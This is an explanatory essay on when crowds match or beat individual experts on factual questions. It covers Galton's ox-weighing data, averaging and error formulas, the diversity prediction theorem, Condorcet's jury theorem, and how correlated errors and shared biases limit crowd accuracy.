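# When crowds match or beat individual experts on matters of fact, and the limits of that evidence

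## What does it mean for a crowd to beat an expert?

When many people answer the same factual question separately, their combined answer is often closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. This is usually called the wisdom of crowds. A crowd here is any group whose separate answers someone combines, even if its members never meet or talk. Much of the interest comes from the stronger claim that a crowd of ordinary people can do as well as an individual expert, meaning one person with recognised training or experience in the subject. Researchers have tested quite different versions of this claim on medical images, news stories, calorie counts and elections.

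The standard example is a weight-judging competition at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907). Visitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote on it a guess at the "dressed" weight of an ox, which is the weight of the carcass once a butcher has prepared it. The best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards afterwards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the remaining 787. He reported that the median (the guess in the middle of the ranking) was 1,207 lb and the true weight 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 per cent. Galton thought this more creditable to "the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than one might have expected.

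Both of those weights are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets in the Galton archive in London. The organiser's letter gives the dressed weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1,197 lb. The median, the 394th of the 787 ranked guesses, is 1,208 lb, so it missed by 11 lb, or about 0.9 per cent. Galton's draft has the weight miscopied as 1,198, and he seems to have noticed later that his subtraction no longer worked and altered the wrong number. The mean was more accurate than the median. Galton (1907), in *The Ballot-Box*, gave it as 1,197 lb when a reader asked about it, apparently without realising that this was exactly right. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, still repeat the uncorrected figures.

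It is less clear how expert this crowd was. Galton wrote that the entrants included butchers and farmers, some of them highly expert at judging cattle, and others who probably relied on hearsay and their own fancies. In *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, a letter to *Nature*, Perry-Coste (1907) objected that this still understated their expertise. He suspected that the great majority of entrants worked with cattle, and that many competed often, compared notes afterwards and corrected their next guess. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, that the worst guesses were too far off for such a crowd, and that people who know little about horses still bet on races. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards include a line for "Occupation".

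Nobody can say how the Plymouth crowd compared with an expert, because Galton scored no expert separately and could not tell which entrants were experts. Mind Matters' *The Wisdom of Crowds* nevertheless says the average beat the vast majority of "both the amateurs and the experts", a comparison that would require entry cards identifying the experts. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) says the average beat every individual guess. That is false on Wallis's reading of the worksheets, where exactly one entrant guessed 1,197 lb. The mean was only as accurate as that guess, and the median was less accurate than roughly one entrant in ten, according to Galton's own table of percentiles.

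### Four claims under one name

A crowd might beat its average member, its best member, one expert from outside the crowd, or a panel of experts as large as the crowd. People often present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

If a crowd's answer is the mean of its members' guesses, arithmetic guarantees that its error is no larger than the average of their errors, however ignorant the crowd is (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022, *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*). The crowd's error is strictly smaller when some guesses fall above the truth and others below it, which *Forecasting* (2020) calls bracketing.

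The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a crowd can have a smaller squared error than its members have on average and still do worse than most of them. Suppose ten people guess the number of beans in a jar that holds 100. Nine say 100 and the tenth says 200. The crowd's mean is 110, so its squared error is 100, while the average squared error of its members is 1,000. Yet nine of the ten members did better than the crowd. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found a similar case in economists' forecasts collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In one round, about 85 per cent of the forecasters were more accurate than the mean of the group's forecasts.

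A median has a different guarantee. It is always at least as close to the truth as half of the guesses. Steyvers and Miller, in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, and many others describe the effect as the crowd doing "better than most of the individuals". That is almost automatically true of a median, but for a mean it has to be tested. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari tested it on 15,455 forecasting rounds from the same Philadelphia survey, with 35 economists in a typical round. The mean beat most of the forecasters in 67 per cent of rounds. Its error averaged about 20 per cent, only slightly better than the average of about 22 per cent for a forecaster picked at random.

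Neither guarantee holds when a crowd votes between categories. Steyvers and Miller give the example of asking people whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois. If 40 people in 100 know that the capital is Springfield, the average member is right 40 per cent of the time, but the majority is wrong.

Beating the best member is much harder. In the Philadelphia rounds, the mean beat every single forecaster 1.5 per cent of the time, and the median 2.6 per cent. This is partly luck, because when 35 people guess, someone will usually land near the truth. The finance professor Jack Treynor got a better result than most. He asked 56 students how many jelly beans were in a jar that held 850. The average guess was 871, and, according to Mind Matters, one student did better. But a single contest is weak evidence, because people retell the ones that came out well. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari cite three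 others, on candies in a jar, the length of a paper strip and the number of pages in a book. The mean was off by 16.5, 1.8 and 28.4 per cent, and the best individual guesses were off by 0.9, 0.4 and 2 per cent.

It is arguably fairer to compare a crowd with the person who does best over many questions than with whoever came closest on one, because nobody could have known beforehand whom to ask. Crowds look stronger in this comparison. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, the crowd ranked at about the 65th percentile of its members on single questions but at about the 85th over a whole topic, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly. Good judges are also hard to identify in advance. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, reports that no demographic attribute or marker of expertise clearly predicted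 who would perform better.

Most people have in mind a crowd beating one outside expert, which is the one claim that Galton's cards cannot support. To test it, researchers have to ask the expert and the crowd the same questions and score both the same way. They have done this fairly often, and crowds have often matched the expert. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, for example, single non-experts chose the right diagnosis 58.6 per cent of the time, groups of eight non-experts 68.5 per cent, and single experts 68.4 per cent.

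How much it means for a crowd to beat an expert depends on how good the expert is at the task. *Calorie Estimation From Pictures of Food* compared five nutrition experts with laypeople at estimating calories from photographs. The experts' errors did not differ statistically from those of the average layperson, and two laypeople together beat the best of the five. The finding is real for calorie estimation, but these experts were easy to beat, and it would be a mistake to expect two laypeople to beat an expert at something the expert practises daily and gets feedback on.

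Researchers rarely test whether a crowd can beat an equally large panel of experts. The skin-lesion study could not, because too few experts had looked at each image. Yet experts gain from pooling too. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate the number of asterisks on a screen after a dozen practice trials with feedback. The practice made them far more accurate, and averaging across people still improved on single estimates. Comparing eight laypeople with one expert therefore mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of numbers. That comparison is the relevant one if the real choice is between eight amateurs today and one specialist next month, but it isn't evidence that expertise adds nothing.

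### Who is in the crowd, and what are they answering?

"Crowd" covers at least three sorts of people. Laypeople, like Treynor's students, have no special experience of the question. Practised amateurs, like a birdwatcher who has kept lists for years or perhaps the regulars at Cornish weight-judging contests, have done the task many times but not as professionals. Professionals do it for a living. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari call their subject *Vox Expertorum* because the Philadelphia forecasters are all professionals. Results for one sort of crowd may not hold for another, and the labels in the studies can mislead. The "non-experts" in the skin-lesion study were users of an online training platform for exactly this kind of image, so they were not representative of the public.

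Questions also differ in whether the answer is a quantity, such as a weight, or a category, such as a diagnosis or a verdict of true or false. Some questions concern future events, and people usually answer those with a probability. These types overlap somewhat, since the ox was alive when people guessed its dressed weight, and the economists were forecasting quantities. Questions about future events are different because nobody, including the expert, can look up the answer at the time.

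The type of question limits which aggregation rule can turn many answers into one. Dietrich and List set out what each rule requires. Plurality, which picks the most common answer, works for any kind of answer, including categories with no natural order. The median requires answers that people can rank from low to high, such as exam grades or ratings from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The mean requires numbers on a scale that isn't arbitrary. If one could measure earthquakes equally well on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of the experts' estimates would depend on the choice of scale.

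A single extreme guess can also distort the mean. If one more entrant at Plymouth had guessed a million pounds, the mean of the cards would have risen from 1,197 lb to about 2,465 lb, while the median would have moved by half a place in the ranking. Other rules for combining guesses give more weight to some members, such as those who did well on "seed" questions, whose answers the organiser already knows.

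### Keeping score

Comparing the accuracy of a crowd and an expert requires a ground truth, which is the answer used to score both, and an account of how that answer was established. The ox was weighed, though a copying error put the published weight off by a pound. The ground truth is much less certain for some other questions. A laboratory test can settle some diagnoses, but for others the "truth" is whatever a group of specialists agreed on. Scoring against their consensus favours individual experts who think like them, and it penalises a crowd for being right where the specialists were wrong. Forecasts have a clearer ground truth, because one can wait for the outcome.

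One test of probability forecasts is calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain is not simply right or wrong on the day, but if the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given that forecast. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale he was using.

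The same paper introduced what researchers now call the Brier score. In its common modern form it is the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent for Monday, 60 per cent for Tuesday and 20 per cent for Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday. The squared gaps are $0.1^2 = 0.01$, $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and their mean is about 0.137. Nearly all of the penalty comes from Tuesday. Someone who said 50 per cent every day would have scored 0.25. (Brier himself added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles everything, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and some later studies follow him.)

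Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who knew only this base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, could have said 30 per cent every time. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which day to carry an umbrella. They would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, worse than the actual forecasts, which told wet days from dry ones fairly well and scored about 0.1.

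The base rate also affects how hard it is to get a good score. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, forecasting a 1 per cent chance of rain every day gets a Brier score of about 0.01 and takes no skill. So a crowd's score of 0.15 can be compared with an expert's 0.20 only if both forecast the same events equally far in advance.

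## Why can many poor estimates combine into a good one?

Averaging helps because part of the error in people's guesses differs from person to person and cancels out. The rest is in the same direction for everyone, so it remains no matter how many people answer.

### Bias and random error

Suppose the true value is $\theta$ and person $i$ guesses

$$x_i = \theta + b + e_i.$$

Here $b$ is the shared bias, which is how far off the average guess would be if everyone in the population the crowd comes from answered. The random error $e_i$ is the rest of person $i$'s error, and it averages zero over the population with variance $\sigma^2$. If someone always guesses high, that personal bias counts as random error here as long as other people tend to guess low.

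The mean of $n$ guesses misses by $b + \bar{e}$, where $\bar{e}$ is the average of the $n$ random errors. Squaring that gives $b^2 + 2b\bar{e} + \bar{e}^2$. The middle term is zero on average. If people err independently, the variance of the sum of their random errors is $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. So the expected squared error of the crowd is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

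The social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, has a third term for errors that move together, which is zero when people err independently.

If laypeople's estimates have a bias of 10 and a random error of typical size $\sigma = 40$, a single estimate has an expected squared error of 100 + 1,600 = 1,700, equivalent to a miss of about 41. The average of 16 estimates has an expected squared error of 100 + 100 = 200, a miss of about 14. With 100 estimates the squared error falls to 116, a miss of just under 11, and with a million the miss is still about 10, the size of the bias. Most of the gain comes from the first dozen or so people.

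The formula also shows when such a crowd can beat an expert. An unbiased expert with a random error of 15 has an expected squared error of 225, and the average of 13 of these laypeople's estimates is enough to do better. If the expert's random error is only 8, the expected squared error is 64, and no crowd of these laypeople can do better, however large, because their bias alone contributes 100.

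The error in a real crowd's average can be mostly bias, or small enough to be explained by random error alone. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, found an example of each in two of the contests mentioned earlier, on candies in a jar and the length of a paper strip. The jar held 636 candies, and the mean of 105 guesses was 531. From the variance that Reia and Fontanari give for these guesses, random error should have moved the mean by only about 22 candies. The mean was 105 too low, so nearly all of the error was bias, and adding another thousand students would hardly have reduced it. The strip was 22.4 cm long and the mean of 139 guesses was 22.0 cm, a difference that random error alone could easily produce. Reia and Fontanari suggest that the students did well because the strip was about as long as a hand span, a length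 they probably knew.

According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the conventional explanation of crowd wisdom assumes that individuals are unbiased and that their errors are not positively correlated. Even if individuals are biased, averaging removes most of their random error, so the crowd still improves on its typical member, although its average doesn't converge on the truth.

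The mean of an unbiased crowd would also beat most of its members much more often than the mean of a real crowd does. Reia and Fontanari took 8,650 rounds of the Philadelphia survey of economists and replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses had the same spread but centred on the right answer. The simulated mean beat most of the individual guesses in 99.8 per cent of rounds, against about two-thirds for the real economists. In 85 per cent of rounds, the real mean was further from the right answer than the mean of unbiased, independent forecasters would plausibly have been (p < 0.05). Some of this error may not come from lasting bias, though. An unforeseen recession throws off every forecast in the same direction, and testing one round at a time can't distinguish that from habitual optimism.

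### The diversity prediction theorem

The formula above describes what to expect on average. Page's diversity prediction theorem describes the guesses that people actually made, and it requires no assumptions about bias or independence. Let $c$ be the mean of the guesses. Split each person's error into two pieces,

$$x_i - \theta = (x_i - c) + (c - \theta),$$

then square both sides and average over the crowd. The cross term is $2(c-\theta)$ times the average of $x_i - c$, which is zero because $c$ is the mean. Rearranging what is left gives

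$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-c)^2.$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their answers around the mean. Page calls the spread "diversity". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this equation is Pythagoras' theorem in $n$ dimensions.

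Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 110 and 150. Their mean is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 900, 100, 100 and 2,500, which average 900. The guesses' squared distances from 105 are 1,225, 225, 25 and 2,025, which average 875. The crowd's squared error equals the first average minus the second (900 − 875 = 25).

Page does the same calculation for Galton's ox. The crowd's squared error (0.6) equals the average squared error of the individual guesses (2,956.0) minus their variance (2,955.4). On Wallis's corrected figures, the crowd's error should be about zero. An average squared error of 2,956 corresponds to a miss of about 54 lb, so individual entrants did much worse on average than the crowd.

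The theorem holds whether added diversity raises or lowers the crowd's error, so it can't be used to predict which will happen. Reia and Fontanari call it incorrect to conclude from the theorem that adding diversity reduces the crowd's error, because the spread and the average error depend on the same guesses, and nobody can change one while holding the other fixed. If the person who guessed 150 had said 250 instead, the spread would have risen from 875 to 5,000, but the average squared error would have risen from 900 to 5,900, and the crowd's squared error from 25 to 900. Sometimes a more extreme guess does help. If the person who guessed 70 had said 50, the spread would have risen to 1,300 and the mean would have been exactly right, even though that person's guess would have been less accurate.

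The theorem is an identity, so it holds whatever the numbers represent. The essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* notes that it would hold just as well for the brightness of fireflies, treated as estimates of something unrelated. The theorem does imply that if two crowds have the same average squared error, the one whose estimates are more spread out has the more accurate mean, as *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains. But checking that the average errors are equal requires knowing the truth, so this is of limited use to somebody choosing a crowd.

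Romaniega quotes a lecture in which Page says that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. Strictly, the diversity only has to be small compared with the average error. But Page also warns in his book *The Diversity Bonus* that picking the three most diverse people makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

When the economists' forecasts were more spread out, the crowd's error tended to be larger. For forecasts of US gross domestic product, Reia and Fontanari found rank correlations between spread and crowd error of 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. Their simulated unbiased forecasters showed the same pattern more strongly, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44, so the pattern does not show that disagreement harms a crowd. It follows from $\sigma^2/n$. When a question is hard, $\sigma^2$ is large, so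 the guesses are more scattered and their mean is less precise.

The theorem also depends on how one measures error. The exact equation holds for squared error and a family of related measures called Bregman divergences, and *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* shows that it holds for no others. The weaker claim, that the mean's error is no larger than the average error, holds for any convex measure, meaning one in which each further unit of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the unit before it, but can fail for other measures. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* imagines a professor who tells the class that they all erred in the same direction, then deducts the square root of each student's error from their grade. If two students are off by 1 and 25, they lose 1 and 5 marks, or 3 on average. Their mean guess is off by 13, so each would lose about 3.6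 marks by using it. On average, they do better under this rule by keeping their own answers, although few real tasks have such small penalties for large errors.

Even with squared error, the crowd is only guaranteed to do at least as well, on average, as a member picked at random. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) show that a simple average may lose its advantage when someone picks the individual less randomly, for instance by skill. Consulting an expert means picking by skill, so a mathematical identity is not enough to establish whether a crowd beats an expert.

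### When is the mean the wrong average?

Guesses at large quantities are usually skewed, because they can't go below zero but have no upper limit. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 beans and five people guess 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The mean is 1,550, which is much too high, but the median and the geometric mean are both exactly 1,000. The geometric mean of five guesses is the fifth root of their product. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting back, so a guess of double the truth and a guess of half the truth cancel.

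According to *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, people represent numbers internally on a roughly logarithmic scale, which is a reason to measure their errors in orders of magnitude. *Crowd control* reports that raw estimates are generally skewed to the right and that their logarithms are much more symmetric. It recommends the median over the mean even for the logarithms, because they usually have a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve. When errors do follow a bell curve, the mean is more precise, and a large crowd needs about 57 per cent more people to match that precision with the median.

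In a small group, the geometric mean is a reasonable compromise between the arithmetic mean and the median. *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean* studied groups of three, in which a wide range of guesses usually came from one outlier. The geometric mean reduces the pull of a very high guess but, unlike the median, still takes its size into account.

But the median and the geometric mean only correct for skew, and the crowd may also be biased. If the jar in the example had held 2,000 beans, the mean of the same five guesses would have been off by 450 and the median by 1,000. People do tend to underestimate large numbers. In the data that *Crowd control* uses, the logarithm of the median guess is about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, which implies a median guess of about 4,000 for a true value of 10,000. A few extremely high guesses can then,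 by luck, bring the mean closer to the truth than the median is.

The evidence is mixed on which average is best. In *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions*, where people estimated the value of jars, the mean and the median did about equally well and the geometric mean did very slightly worse. It is probably best to choose the rule before seeing the answer, because with three averages to pick from afterwards, one will often look accurate.

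In the economists' forecasts of gross domestic product, skew was no guide to correcting the mean. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, argues that a crowd's mean should err in the direction of the longer tail, so that a long tail of low guesses goes with a mean that is too low. Reia and Fontanari found almost no such relation in the forecasts once they separated short-range from long-range ones, with correlations between 0.01 and −0.12.

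### Condorcet's jury theorem

With yes-or-no questions there is nothing to average, and the usual rule is a majority vote. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, has two premises. Voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability $p$ of being right, with $p$ greater than ½. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters $n$ and approaches 1. That probability is

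$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half of the voters are right.

Suppose each voter is independently right 60 per cent of the time. With three voters, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and exactly two with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure rises to about 75 per cent, and with 101 to about 98 per cent.

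Adding two voters to a group makes its majority more likely to be right when each voter's chance of being right, $p$, is above one half. The newcomers can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. They correct the result if the group was wrong by one vote and both of them are right, and they make it wrong if the group was right by one vote and both of them are wrong. The first case happens more often, in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$, which is three to two when $p$ is 0.6.

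When $p$ is 0.4, the ratio reverses and each extra pair makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority of 11 is then right about 25 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 per cent. The question about the capital of Illinois has this problem, so a large crowd gets it wrong almost every time, and by a margin that makes the wrong answer look trustworthy.

The assumption that everyone is equally competent also matters. If an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time joins a majority vote with two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 74 per cent of the time. Without the expert, it takes 17 of the 60-per-cent voters to match the expert's accuracy. One remedy is to give better judges more weight. But unweighted majority voting is surprisingly hard to beat consistently, according to Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) in *The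 hybrid confirmation tree*, partly because it doesn't require estimating anything from noisy data.

It is hard to believe that a huge crowd is practically infallible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises behind it. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if the evidence is inconclusive, adding jurors cannot make it conclusive.

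### Surowiecki's conditions

The journalist James Surowiecki popularised the subject in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), which gives four conditions for a crowd to be wise. *Wisdom of Crowds cluster ensemble* (2016) lists them as diversity of opinion, independence, decentralisation and aggregation. Each corresponds roughly to something in the formulas.

Diversity of opinion means that each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts. It affects how much of the members' error is shared bias ($b^2$) and how much is individual variation ($\sigma^2$). If the members of two crowds are equally inaccurate, with the same $b^2 + \sigma^2$, averaging helps more in the crowd with the larger $\sigma^2$.

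Independence means that the people around someone don't determine that person's opinion. It justifies dividing $\sigma^2$ by $n$, or multiplying the voters' probabilities in Condorcet's sum. Decentralisation means that people specialise and draw on local knowledge. This makes them less likely to make the same mistakes, which keeps Page's third term small, and it may also make each of them more accurate. Aggregation is taking the mean in the first formula and counting votes in Condorcet's.

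None of the four conditions requires $b$ to be small or $p$ to exceed ½, so a crowd can satisfy all of them and still be badly wrong. Reia and Fontanari borrow an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which everyone in France has to state India's gross domestic product. The average answer would probably be far off, because most of the sixty million people would know almost nothing about the Indian economy, even if they answered independently and each had their own reasons.

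## What happens when members of a crowd make the same mistake?

The formula $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$ assumes that people's random errors are independent. But people in the same country read the same news and learn the same rules of thumb, and economists use similar models. If one member of such a group guesses too high on a question, the others are likely to do the same. This makes a crowd less useful than its size suggests, even if it has no bias on average.

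### The error of a correlated crowd

As with the economists' forecasts, one question isn't enough to tell shared bias from correlated error. Over many questions, a bias keeps its direction, whereas correlated errors may average out to zero. An organiser can subtract a known, steady bias, but not an error whose direction changes unpredictably between questions.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the random errors of any two members. The covariance of their errors is then $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the sum of $n$ errors consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, which makes $n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ and adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the crowd's mean,

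$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right].$$

If $\rho$ is 0, this is the earlier formula. If $\rho$ is 1, everyone makes the same error and the bracket equals 1 however many people answer. For values in between, a larger crowd shrinks only the second part of the bracket, so the squared error levels off at $b^2 + \rho\sigma^2$.

The effective crowd size is the number of independent people whose average would be as precise. Setting $\sigma^2/m$ equal to $\sigma^2[\rho + (1-\rho)/n]$ and solving for $m$ gives

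$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which never exceeds $1/\rho$. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten people are worth about 5.3 independent people, a hundred are worth about 9.2, and no crowd is worth more than 10.

Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Robin Hogarth had derived a formula in 1978 for deciding how many experts to consult, and Broomell and Budescu show in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that it is essentially equivalent to Clemen and Winkler's.

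Hogarth's version uses the correlation between a judge's answers and the truth, which psychologists call validity. It implies that a less accurate judge can be the better one to add. Suppose the first judge has a validity of 0.6. If a second judge is just as good, but the two judges' answers correlate at 0.8, their average has a validity of only 0.63. If the second judge has a validity of 0.5, but the answers correlate at 0.2, the average has a validity of 0.71. (Both figures assume that the two judges' answers are equally spread out.)

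### How many laypeople is an expert worth?

Suppose laypeople have a bias of 5, a random error of typical size 30 and a correlation of 0.1. Experts have no bias, a random error of 12 and a correlation of 0.3. One expert has an expected squared error of 144. One layperson has $25 + 900 = 925$, a typical error of about 30, and a crowd of $n$ laypeople has

$$25 + 900\left[0.1 + \frac{0.9}{n}\right] = 115 + \frac{810}{n}.$$

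A crowd of 28 laypeople matches one expert, whose typical error is 12 (a mean squared error of 144). If the laypeople's errors had been independent, eight people would have been enough. A crowd of 100 beats the expert, with a typical error of 11.1.

Even an unlimited number of these laypeople can't beat the average of two experts. The experts' average has an expected squared error of $144 \times (0.3 + 0.35) = 93.6$, or a typical error of about 9.7, while the lay crowd's typical error can't fall below $\sqrt{115}$, about 10.7. Correlation contributes 90 of that 115, and bias contributes the other 25.

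The number of laypeople needed to match one expert is very sensitive to the correlation between the laypeople's errors. If that correlation were 0.13 instead of 0.1, it would take 392 laypeople, and at 0.14 no crowd would be large enough. Researchers rarely know a correlation to the second decimal place, so I would not put much weight on a general claim that a particular number of laypeople equals one expert.

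When errors are correlated, the spread of a crowd's answers also makes its mean look more precise than it is. The hundred laypeople's answers differ only because of the part of their error that they don't share. On a single question, their answers have a standard deviation of about 28, so the usual standard error of their mean is about 2.8, but the mean misses by about 11.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes a similar calculation for committees. Twelve evaluators whose personal biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent evaluators would, though averaging their scores cuts random noise to 29% of a single evaluator's. A grant panel that grows from three members to twelve will therefore score more consistently, but if its members all trained the same way, it will keep almost all of their shared bias.

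### Experts share errors too

The correlation between real experts may be higher than the 0.3 in the example. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, so the 13 of them were worth about 1.6 independent people. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

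These figures may overstate the problem. Two people who are usually right will usually agree, so their errors may be less correlated than their forecasts. But if the experts' errors in the example did correlate at 0.8, two experts would have a typical error of 11.4, and 56 laypeople could match them. A very large panel of experts would also do no better than a very large lay crowd.

Broomell and Budescu explain the correlations with a model in which each expert takes a weighted average of the available cues, such as medical tests or past sales, and adds random noise. Experts agree more when they weight the cues similarly, when there are more cues, and above all when the cues are correlated. Suppose one doctor looks only at one blood test and another looks only at a different one. If the two tests correlate at 0.8, the doctors' opinions will also correlate at 0.8, apart from noise, even though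 they used no evidence in common. Hiring experts who rely on different cues therefore helps less when the cues are strongly correlated.

### Biases that whole crowds share

Betting on American football is useful for studying shared bias because the right answer is known by the end of the game and the fans care about being right. Bookmakers set a point spread, the number of points by which they expect the favourite to win. A bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than the spread. If the spread is seven points and the favourite wins by three, people who bet on the underdog win their bets.

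In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and colleagues had enthusiastic football fans wager more than $20,000 over a season against spreads that the researchers had raised to disadvantage the favourites. A wise crowd would have picked mostly underdogs. According to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a summary from the University of Chicago, the fans picked favourites 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers warned them that the spreads had been raised, they still picked favourites 83 per cent of the time. The bias also grew over the season, which Simmons and colleagues attribute to how people explained their wins and losses to themselves.

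On the blog Data Colada, Simmons attributes the bias to people's first impressions, which ignore the spread and are based on the easier question of which team will win. The answer is usually the favourite, and people rarely change their minds. In Condorcet's terms, each fan was right less than half the time, so adding more fans would have made the majority more likely to be wrong.

When the fans instead estimated how many points one team would win by, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. They could have bet sensibly by comparing these estimates with the spread, but they did not use what they knew when asked to choose a side. The experiment probably exaggerates how much money this mistake loses in ordinary betting, because picking favourites against the bookmakers' own spreads is roughly as good as tossing a coin.

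Whole crowds also share a tendency to underestimate large numbers. *Crowd control* reports a slope of about 0.9 between the logarithms of guess and truth, which means a crowd will guess about 250,000 when the answer is a million. The slope was 0.91 on 98 questions from an earlier study. In a new experiment with 216 students, it was 0.88 on 18 of the old questions and 0.91 on 18 new ones. The slope was similar for general knowledge and for counting objects. The paper also describes an experiment in which people underestimated the number of dots on every sheet they saw, from 36 dots to 1,010. One proposed cause is that the mind compresses large quantities when it perceives them.

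A bias this regular can be partly corrected. If the median guess is 4,000, its base-10 logarithm is about 3.6. Dividing that by the slope of 0.9 gives about 4.0, which corresponds to an answer of 10,000. But the slope is an average over many questions, and the correction would make the answer worse whenever the crowd was already right.

People overestimate the population share of small groups. YouGov asked Americans what percentage of adults belonged to each of 43 groups. The average guess was 21 per cent for transgender people, whose true share was 0.6 per cent, and 30 per cent for gays and lesbians, whose true share was 3 per cent. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* reports that respondents to a YouGov survey thought 30 per cent of Americans lived in New York City, when the true figure is 3 per cent.

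Some of this is probably due to skew, which taking the median would reduce. But if more than half of a crowd guesses too high, the median will be too high as well. *The Effects of Perceived Neighborhood Immigrant Population Size on Preferences for Redistribution* cites a study of six countries by Alesina and colleagues in which 86.6 per cent of Americans overestimated the number of immigrants. Sweden had the lowest share of people who overestimated, at 61.8 per cent.

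Researchers disagree about the cause. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, attribute the errors to the way people handle uncertainty. Someone who is unsure of a group's size moves their estimate towards the size they expect of groups in general. If their impression is that a group makes up 3 per cent of the population, but they don't trust it and go halfway towards a typical figure of 40 per cent, they will say about 21 per cent. Hedging this way can be sensible for one person, but if everybody hedges in the same direction, averaging their answers doesn't remove the error.

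In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) argue that this can't be the whole explanation. Their experiments suggest that people notice and remember members of minorities more because they are rare, and so overestimate how common they are even before being asked for a number. The disagreement affects how well the bias can be corrected. If people have roughly accurate impressions and distort them only when answering, one could try to undo the distortion mathematically, much as with large numbers, but this would help less if the impressions themselves are wrong.

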